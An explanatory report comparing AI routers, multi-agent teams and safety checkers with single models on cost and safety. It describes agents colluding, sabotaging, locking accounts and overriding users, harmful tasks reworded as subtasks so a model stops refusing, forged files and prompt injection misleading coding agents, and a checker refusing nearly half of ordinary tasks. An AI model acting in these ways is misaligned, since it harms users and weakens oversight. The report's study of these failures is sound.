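Developers often compare their router with an expensive model that few customers should be using. Zhang and colleagues report that their router, Avengers-Pro, can match Claude Opus 4.1 at 92% lower cost. But in the same experiment, the open model Qwen3-thinking, used on its own, scored higher than Opus and cost 88% less. Avengers-Pro's saving compared with GPT-5, the best single model, was 27%.

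Zhang and colleagues may also have tested the single models on different questions from the router. They report a 7% gain over GPT-5, compared with 4% in LLMRouterBench. They tested the router on the 30% of questions it had not learned from, but GPT-5's GPQA score of 84.85% corresponds to 168 correct answers out of all 198 questions, so they seem to have scored GPT-5 on the whole set. Differences between the two sets of questions could account for some of the gain.

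LLMRouterBench gives every system the same test questions, but it isn't fully independent, because several of its authors also developed Avengers-Pro. LLMRouterBench also picks the best of 101 values of *α* after seeing the test results. An operator has to choose *α* beforehand and would probably do a little worse.

Another reason is that the training and test questions usually come from the same datasets. A router can then do well by recognising the style of a dataset and remembering which model did best on it. *The Avengers* (2025), an earlier paper on the clustering method, reports an extreme case in which, with more than 140 clusters, accuracy rose towards the oracle's on the questions used to choose the models but fell sharply on new ones. Real requests differ even more from the training data. R2-Router's score in the SCRouterBench tests, for example, was about two-thirds lower on requests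 from unfamiliar sources.

Many published routers also choose among old models. The routers that Lu and colleagues trained on RouterBench choose among models such as GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. RouterDC, which ranked last by RouterArena's main score, chooses among seven small models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3. A large saving from routing among old models may be worth nothing today if one newer, cheaper model outperforms all of them.

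### One attempt is a weak rival for a team

Researchers usually test a team of agents by comparing it with one model answering once. The team makes many more calls, so it might win just because it has more chances to get the answer right. A simple alternative is to ask one model the same question several times and take a majority vote, without discussion.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine studies of teams for this problem. The team had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led when the single model could also answer several times. For example, in an experiment by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, on average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they debated, was right 74.7% of the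 time and cost less than the debate.

Even that vote used far fewer tokens than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers cost as many tokens as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, if each agent reads the others' latest answers before replying:

number of answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, *r* is 0.5 and the result is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair comparison is therefore between this debate and a vote among 20 answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, where both methods used the same number of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points below voting on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

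Automatically generated teams also scored consistently lower than voting over one model's repeated answers in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), although they cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatic ones and were more cost-efficient.

### Which tasks gain from being split

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents that debated, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The comparison covered 260 combinations across six benchmarks.

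The table shows the average success rates for one agent and for a team with a coordinator.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | Routine office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
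| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Using several agents helped on the financial tasks because the work can be split into separate parts. One agent can read the news, another can search company filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and often did not search deeply enough.

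In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, arranges the stone and completes the item. The coordinator assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the available materials to a second and crafting the item to a third. Only the third job needed an agent, and the messages between them used up much of the budget. All four types of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, and independent agents did worst, at 17.0%.

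Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but no team did better than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified. Across all tasks and kinds of team, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, so the kind of task matters much more than whether there is a team.

Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total steps for teams and single agents, but their spending still differed. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, while single agents took 7.2. The extra work may explain part of the teams' gain in finance, but teams did worse elsewhere despite it. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are also imprecise, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

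From these data, Kim and colleagues conclude that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to do harm when it succeeds more often. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, and coordination still adds overhead. Their full statistical model, which also considers factors such as the number of tools, predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases set aside for testing. But on Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time and adding a coordinator still made results worse, so a low success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help.

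### Customer service, with a spending limit

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database, and a third gave advice on company policy. All three ran on the same model and together could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent needed for all but its longest conversations. The experiment involved six models and about 7,950 conversations.

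These five results show the range. The last column compares the number of tokens written in a typical conversation.

| Model | Customers | One agent | Team | Tokens written by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 2.9 times as many |
| GPT-5 nano | Telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-5 mini | Airline | 74.7% | 58.0% | 5.2 times as many |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% | 5.8 times as many |
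| Gemini 3 Flash | Telephone | 91.3% | 10.7% | 5.4 times as many |

The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's technical checks. In the other, shown in the first row, the difference was too small to be meaningful. The rule clearly predicted a gain in the combinations in the second and fourth rows, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Many teams ran out of tokens before finishing, including 68% of those in the last row. But even without a token limit, the team at best matched a single agent, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens.

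However, this team had a serious design fault. The coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent followed exactly only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change records. Yang and Shi found a fix that raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment with it. A better-designed team might lose by less. When a different model played the airline customers, the team with GPT-5 nano beat the single agent by ten points.

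### An argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent might have an advantage. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that one agent writes for another after reading *C*. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

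where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue from the original but cannot add one. An agent that makes perfect use of *C* will therefore do at least as well as one that reads only *M*.

Real models don't make perfect use of what they read, especially when it is long or full of distractions, so a good summary may help the next agent find the important facts. The theorem also doesn't rule out a gain when agents start with different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that discussion can make good use of extra computation even when it brings no new information, so only experiments can show whether it beats voting at the same cost.

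Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, comparing a single agent with five kinds of team on the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the smallest budget, the debating team led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say this is too little for useful reasoning. They also found that Google's software did not enforce the budget reliably for Gemini 2.5. A team makes several calls, so it could produce more reasoning than a single agent with the same nominal budget.

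All three experiments used teams of copies of one model. The results are good evidence about dividing work, but they don't test the main argument for specialised models, that one may plan better and another may write better code. The Conductor and Fugu do combine different models, but their published comparisons don't hold spending equal. A well-chosen mixture of models could still outperform the best single model at the same cost, even where a team of identical agents does worse.

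### What a fair comparison must count

The total cost of a team includes the coordinator's work and all the text that agents read from each other. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice for this reason, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 coordinates three Claude Sonnet 5.5 workers on a request of 5,000 tokens. At Anthropic's prices, ignoring discounts for cached input, the costs might be:

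| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus plans the work | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4 cents |
| Three workers read the request and write reports | 15,000 | 6,000 | 9 cents |
| Opus rereads the request and plan, reads the reports and writes the answer | 12,000 | 1,000 | 6.8 cents |
| Total | 32,000 | 8,000 | 19.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues counted only the text written by the workers when they tested E³-ORCH. Counted that way, the cost here would be 6 cents instead of 19.8. A fair test would give Opus alone the full 19.8 cents, enough to read the request and write 8,900 tokens of reasoning and answer. The total should also include a checker's calls and any failed attempts.

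Systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that a single agent used more tokens than a team but cost about half as much (7 cents per run compared with 15), because most of its tokens were cached input. It also finished in 40 seconds, while the team took 130. Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote in an early trial, so a limit on written tokens alone doesn't count most of the text. Money is usually the best common measure for an operator, with time reported separately.

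The costs don't always need to be exactly equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a team shows a real gain if it beats a rival that spent at least as much, and no gain if it fails to beat a rival that spent no more. By this standard, Avengers-Pro's small lead over GPT-5 counts as a gain. The loss by Yang and Shi's multi-agent team counts against its design, because the team generated several times as many tokens as the single agent. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini solved 29.6% of tasks alone and 34.8% in a medium-sized team, but the team cost more, so this doesn't show a gain at equal cost. A larger team cost even more and solved only 31.5%.

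For a fair comparison, the tester should also try the single model at several levels of reasoning effort and, where the task allows, take a vote among its repeated answers. A router should also have to beat a short list that assigns a model to each kind of work. The tester should choose all settings before seeing the test questions, and some of those questions should come from sources that were not used to build the router.

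Finally, comparisons should use current models, and none in this section includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Newer pools of models could make routing more worthwhile, because price gaps have grown. In LLMRouterBench, GPT-5's output cost about 17 times as much per token as that of Qwen3-235B, the cheap model paired with it in several routers. By November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's most expensive models cost 80 times as much as their cheapest. Newer models could make coordinators less worthwhile, because under Kim and colleagues' rule, splitting a task becomes less likely to help as single agents get better at it.

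## Whether combined systems produce safer outputs than a single model

A combined system can be safer than one of its models and less safe than another, so any comparison has to specify which model is the baseline. An operator who could use the safest model in the pool for everything should compare the system with that model. An operator who plans to add a coordinator or checker to a model already in use should compare the combined system with that model alone. The pool's average safety is the least demanding baseline, because it is what an operator would expect from picking a model at random.

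Two studies report enough results to try all three. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex by placing files with false information among genuine ones. They counted how often a system accepted the false information on questions it had answered correctly without those files. Ding and colleagues used 300 desktop tasks with hidden dangers and counted the tasks on which an agent did harm in at least one of three attempts.

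The table shows how often each combination failed and how often its members failed when working alone. The desktop figures combine results that Ding and colleagues report separately for two groups of tasks.

| Test | Coordinator | Worker | Coordinator's model alone | Worker's model alone | Average of the two | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False files, Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
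| False files, Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 32.2% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Desktop tasks, CoAct-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73.0% | 95.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Desktop tasks, CoAct-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 90.7% |

In the first three rows, the team was safer than its worker but less safe than its coordinator. Adding Sonnet as a coordinator therefore improved safety compared with using UI-TARS alone, but not compared with using Sonnet alone. In the last row, a team of two copies of Sonnet did harm more often than a single copy.

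These rates also depend on both caution and skill. UI-TARS never refused a task, yet it did harm on only 8 of the 13 tasks that involved running malicious code, while the more cautious Sonnet did harm on 10. A clumsy agent can look safe because it fails to complete harmful tasks, and a team that completes more tasks will also complete more of the harmful ones. A fair test therefore has to record refusals as well as harm. It also needs harmless tasks, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

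### Routers

In principle, a router can be safer than every model in its pool. Suppose half of all harmful requests are about hacking and half are about harassment. Model A complies with 2% of the hacking requests and 10% of the harassment requests, and model B's rates are reversed. Either model alone complies with 6% of all harmful requests, while a router that always sends each request to the model less likely to comply reduces this to 2%.

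Published tests don't show that combined systems produce safer outputs than a single model. The routers that Kassem and colleagues tested made the system much less safe than GPT-4o alone. On unfamiliar categories, Bhatti and Vaddina's router usually picked the model that an operator would have chosen as safest anyway. SCRouter did better than other routers on security requests, but that comparison doesn't show whether using the pool's most secure model for every request would have been even safer.

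The most secure model might not be much use, since it ranked only ninth of the 12 models in utility. The better argument for safety routing may be that it can offer similar safety with more useful answers. Testing this would require comparing the router with the most secure model on both measures.

### Coordinators and workers

In the desktop tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone did harm on 73.0% of the tasks. CoAct-1, with GPT-5 as the coordinator and Sonnet as the worker, did harm on 92.7%. Ding and colleagues did not test GPT-5 alone, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of using GPT-5 from the effect of dividing the work. With Sonnet in both roles, the rate was 90.7%, which is better evidence that dividing the work caused the increase.

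CoAct-1 could take up to 25 steps per task, while Sonnet alone could take only 15, so the team also had more time to complete something harmful. In a follow-up experiment, Ding and colleagues separated the effect of the subtasks from the rest of the team. They took 43 tasks that Sonnet alone had always refused at the first step and that the team had never refused. For each task, they joined the coordinator's subtasks into one long instruction and gave it to Sonnet working alone. Sonnet did harm on 79.1% of these tasks, compared with 27.9% when it received the user's original wording. The second figure is above zero because Sonnet does not refuse consistently. The effect on the full set is probably smaller, since the experiment used only tasks on which the two systems had differed completely. But the result shows that rewording a harmful task as subtasks can by itself make a model much more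 likely to carry it out.

Teaming two Sonnets raised the harm rate most on tasks where Sonnet alone had a relatively low rate. On tasks that involved sabotaging a computer system, the rate rose from 42.9% for Sonnet alone to 85.7% for the team. On fraud and forgery, it rose from 42.1% to 78.9%. The team did slightly better on misleading pop-up windows, which deceived it 88% of the time, compared with 94% for Sonnet alone.

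Larger subtasks made CoAct-1 somewhat safer. Almost all of its refusals came from the coordinator, before it had handed out any work. In a test on 80 tasks, the coordinator refused 5 when each subtask could take at most two steps, and 15 when it had to pass on the whole job as one subtask of up to 20 steps. The worker refused only one or two tasks in either case. To describe a whole job in one instruction, the coordinator has to state what the job is, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money.

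Wang and Mannby found that a weak worker model can also cause harm. In a second test in Claude Code, with more persuasive false material, Opus 5 accepted the false information once in 180 trials when it read the files itself, but 75 times when it had to rely on reports from Haiku 4.5. Haiku's reports left out the signs of forgery in almost half the trials. Opus also failed, accepting the false claim in 21 of the 96 trials where the report did mention those signs.

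The paper's title overstates this result. Haiku alone accepted the false information in 136 of 180 trials (76%), compared with 42% for the team, so the team was clearly safer than its weakest agent.

Delegation to an equally strong model did almost no harm. When the worker was of the same class as the coordinator, Claude Code accepted the false information in none of 180 trials in either test, and Codex did so once in 180. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' result for two copies of Sonnet, but the workers probably failed for different reasons in the two studies. A worker that reads a forged file has the evidence it needs, so a more capable worker can detect the forgery. A worker that receives only a subtask may lack the facts that would make it refuse, and a stronger model would lack them too unless the coordinator passed on more of the context.

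Wang and Mannby designed most of their forgeries to be detectable by a careful reader. When one lacked the usual clues, Opus alone accepted the false information in 175 of 180 trials, and the team did so in 173. Delegation therefore adds risk mainly where the stronger model would have caught the problem. The experiment also required the coordinators to delegate, whereas in normal use they might have opened the files themselves. The same kind of forgery did not work in a code repository, where a quick search is enough to check a claim.

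Commands hidden in a file were less effective than false evidence. Every system that Wang and Mannby tested with a file containing explicit instructions to the reader resisted them. This attack, known as prompt injection, has been a major concern of developers, and models may have learned to recognise it, whereas a false record contains no command for them to refuse.

Simple precautions also helped. In one set of 40 trials, the team accepted the false information 15 times without any protection. A verifier that made the worker quote the original record reduced this to three, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. A coordinator instructed to read the record itself made no errors. But in the harder Claude Code test, Opus took 6.3 turns with its tools when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated, so the safest option gives up some of the saving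 that makes delegation attractive.

### Agents that meet as equals

Some systems have no coordinator with authority over the rest, and their agents may serve different people. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. In experiments on groups of Claude agents, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

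冷眸 (2026) reports in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the study, that agents that set prices could collude through public signals, even without talking to each other. 冷眸 also reports that agents with conflicting goals sometimes locked accounts or shut down programs before working out the source of the conflict. These harms require more than one agent, so comparing how often systems comply with harmful requests would miss them.

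The same study tested honest error by scattering the important facts among the members of a group. The best result was about 85% correct, below what a single agent could achieve with all the facts. More suspicious agents suppressed correct objections, while more open ones were easier to manipulate. Wang and Mannby's trials may therefore understate the drawbacks of suspicion as a defence, because they counted the false records that a system accepted but not the true corrections that it rejected.

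*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. The study simulated groups of people who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with either a single agent serving everyone or a separate agent for each person. The group's results were worse with separate agents in all four environments. Depending on the model and the environment, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

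The remedies differed too. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. A single agent that serves everyone receives everyone's wishes directly, so the gap may be due more to information than to the number of agents. People from competing companies may also be unwilling to share an agent, in which case the safer arrangement isn't available to them.

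Giving safety instructions to each member of a group might seem an obvious precaution. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested this in 1,584 simulations. In each one, ten agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, varied how many of the ten had instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people, then measured the group's behaviour with an index:

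index = *z*(private thoughts) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective statements)

Each term is a share of the agents' statements, and *z* converts it to standard deviations from the average. A higher index means a worse result.

The instructions lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". In a larger study of 16 languages, the instructions had the intended effect in eight and either had no clear effect or made things worse in the other eight. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three different models, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

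This is evidence that a safety test in English may not predict how a group behaves in another language. The study did not include a single model for comparison, so it does not show that groups are less safe than single models. The measurements are also crude. Software counted sexual and protective statements by keyword, so an agent that named an abuse to object to it could raise the index. The safety instructions were always in English, and the mixture of languages may have contributed to the results in the non-English tests.

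### Separate checkers

The best result for a combined system comes from the same desktop tasks on which teams did badly. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, a safety system that monitors an agent's screen and reasoning at every step and rewrites the reasoning when it detects danger. The small model EvoCUA-8B did harm on 94.0% of the tasks alone and on 16.0% with MirrorGuard. Claude Opus 4.5, the safest single model in the study, did harm on 48.0%. EvoCUA-8B with MirrorGuard also did less harm than Opus on two other benchmarks, 4.1% compared with 44.3% on one and 2.0% compared with 9.3% on the other.

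But the guarded system refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. Refusing that often at random would have cut the harm by at most about half, so MirrorGuard evidently distinguishes some dangerous situations from safe ones. Still, few people would want an assistant that refuses nearly half of its ordinary tasks. The guard was less effective with UI-TARS, which still did harm on 52.3% of the tasks, slightly more than Opus alone.

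The most useful comparison would be Opus with and without the guard, but Ding and colleagues could not make it because MirrorGuard needs a model's raw reasoning, which Anthropic does not provide. They did try adding a safety instruction to the prompt, which requires no second model. On 50 tasks where Opus had done harm in every attempt, the instruction reduced its harm rate from 100% to 50%. Sonnet's harm rate fell only from 98% to 84%.

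A checker can refuse less often. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the cost of running the model. But it only screened for requests about a few kinds of weapon, a narrower task than guarding a desktop agent, which requires checking emails, websites and programs of every sort.

The model that responds may also be able to serve as the checker. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This costs little because the conversation is already cached and the assessment is only a few tokens long.

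When Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations, it flagged 78% of those that a stronger, separate classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Much of the benefit of a checker may therefore come from reviewing the conversation a second time, even if the same model does it. However, these figures measure agreement with another classifier, and both could miss the same misuse. An attacker who has persuaded a model that a request is harmless may also have influenced its assessment. Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside other methods, and since June has used it to find large-scale misuse that those methods had not identified.

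For agents, the alternative to an automatic checker is often a person. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Over time, many stop reading them closely. In auto mode, classifiers decide instead. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the actions may have been harmless. But to make the product safer, a classifier only has to do better than a distracted user, which is easier than doing better than an attentive one.

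Anthropic combined several safeguards in a much larger experiment. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, all running an early version of Fable 5.2. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access, and could reach the team's shared files and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed every action, though not in real time.

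Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that teams of agents can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. The experiment doesn't show whether the team was safer than one agent, because it didn't test a single agent under the same controls. The task was also unusually easy to check. The proof language Lean verifies every step, so a mistaken argument could waste time but not pass as a valid proof, whereas a report on a company's finances has no equivalent test.

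Large teams of agents also give a safety classifier more chances to fail. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 1% of the dangerous ones. An agent that takes 1,000 actions then has about a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous action past the classifier, and a thousand such agents would get one past it on average. A single agent that needed a million actions to do the same job would face the same risk, so a fair comparison should count failures per finished job rather than per agent.

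A reviewer also needs access to the original evidence. In simulations by Wang and Mannby, five strong models each read a worker's report and gave a final answer. If the worker had accepted false information, the strong models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 trials when they could also see the source. A reviewer that sees only a summary may therefore add cost but little safety.

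### Votes and debate

A vote on whether to block a request has a setting that a vote on the right answer lacks, which is how many judges must agree. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 2% |
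| Any of the three can block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | Less than 0.001% |

Letting any one of three judges block makes the system very safe but nearly triples the false positives. A majority vote is safer than a single judge and produces fewer false positives, but it costs three times as much. The gains would be smaller in practice, because the language models that Yang and Kohli tested as judges made many of the same mistakes. An operator can also make one judge stricter by lowering its threshold, without paying for two more. A fair test would therefore compare a panel with a single judge at the same rate of false positives, and preferably at the same cost.

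There is less evidence that debate makes outputs safer. Most tests of debate among agents measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, and a simple vote on the agents' first answers often did as well or better. Debate can also spread errors, because some models give up a correct answer when another agent contradicts them. Wang and Mannby had each model answer a question from a text, then removed the text and had another agent say the answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 133 of 180 correct answers, while GPT-5.5 abandoned none. When the text stayed available, 12 of the 13 models kept all their correct answers, even when the other agent posed as an expert and cited a source. A debate among weaker models is therefore likely to be safer if every participant can reread the evidence.

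### Where fair comparisons are missing

The evidence covers some kinds of harm better than others.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests | Hidden dangers and false information | Honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Less safe than the stronger model in one small test | No fair comparison | Slightly fewer than the best single model |
| Coordinator with workers | No fair comparison | Less safe than a strong model alone, if workers are weak or lack context | Fewer on some tasks that divide easily, often more on others |
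| Agents as equals | No fair comparison | No fair comparison | Worse results than one agent serving everyone |
| Separate checker | Safer, with few refusals when the check is narrow | Safer, but with many refusals | Fewer when the checker can see the source |
| Votes and debate | No fair comparison | No fair comparison | Fewer with votes, little further gain from debate |

Ding and colleagues list harm rates for teams only under harmless instructions, so their results for hidden dangers may not apply to openly harmful requests. They found that agents did much less harm when the same tasks came with openly malicious instructions. A coordinator receives the user's request before it divides the work, so it might refuse an openly harmful one as reliably as a single model would.

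None of the comparisons holds spending equal, either. A team with a cheap worker may cost less than a strong model alone, and the operator could spend the difference on a checker. An operator using a single model could spend the same money on having it review its own work. Wang and Mannby's design is a good starting point for a fairer test because it compares the strong model, the weak model, a mixed team and a team of equals on the same questions. Researchers could add the same guard to all four, include some harmless tasks to measure refusals, and record what each system costs.

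## What users should be told when a safety check changes the model

People often choose a model deliberately, and some pay extra for it, so they have reason to object when a safety check switches them to another. Users complain that they don't always find out when a different model has answered, and that the checks often flag harmless requests. Providers reply that refusing flagged requests or delaying a model's release would be worse than switching models.

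### ChatGPT in September 2025

OpenAI announced its safety routing as a measure for sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress". Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that the test began on the last weekend of September 2025. ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. After strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, OpenAI's Nick Turley explained the test in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley wrote that the system applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress.

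The Decoder reported on one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Others saw similar results, though such tests can't show how common the switches were in ordinary use. On OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying customer complained that they couldn't keep a conversation on GPT-4o and asked about opting out.

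ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, which is weak disclosure because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. If each message is routed separately, the question might also go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply that made them suspicious.

Sharma reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* that OpenAI kept this policy when it changed the router in October. Turley's post gives no reason for leaving out a notice. One possible reason is that people in distress might feel rejected if they learned software had flagged them. A small label with the model's name would carry less of that risk.

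A similar complaint arose in February 2026 over Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, Codex switched from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that a test version of the command-line tool already showed a notice of the switch and that other versions would follow within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber describes noticing that Codex was slower and felt different, then finding GPT-5.2 in the logs. OpenAI mostly checked whole accounts at the time, so a false positive could also affect unrelated work.

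### Claude Fable's visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of safeguard, which later accounts often confuse. One was a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, which was public from the start, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time it happened. The other covered work on frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Anthropic described it in the system card, a 319-page safety document, but users would not see it in operation.

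The hidden safeguard did not switch models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, which lists three ways of making Fable itself less effective:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
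- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts only a small number of parameters.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent more, which would make the share smaller, but the effect on an AI research team could still have been large.

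According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research while hindering everyone else.

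On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June. Under the new policy, flagged requests of this kind fall back to an Opus model with a notice, as in the other categories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the original design as a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the text Willison quotes, Fable "will not fall back to a different model".

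Whether a safety check switches to a weaker model or deliberately weakens Fable matters because a weaker model still tries to give a good answer. A deliberately weakened Fable might give an engineer slow code, and the engineer might conclude that nothing faster was possible.

Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the restriction also protects the lead that the US and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

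### Why so many harmless requests are flagged

A classifier gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that a request is dangerous. If *L* is the expected damage from helping with a dangerous request and *B* is the cost of needlessly flagging a harmless one, flagging is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

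If a needless refusal wastes $1 of a user's time and helping with a dangerous request does $100,000 of damage, the operator should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Most flagged requests may then be harmless, even if the classifier's estimates are perfect. If the system falls back to a good model instead of refusing, and a needless flag therefore costs only 10 cents, the best threshold drops to about one in a million. Fallback thus gives the operator a reason to accept more false positives.

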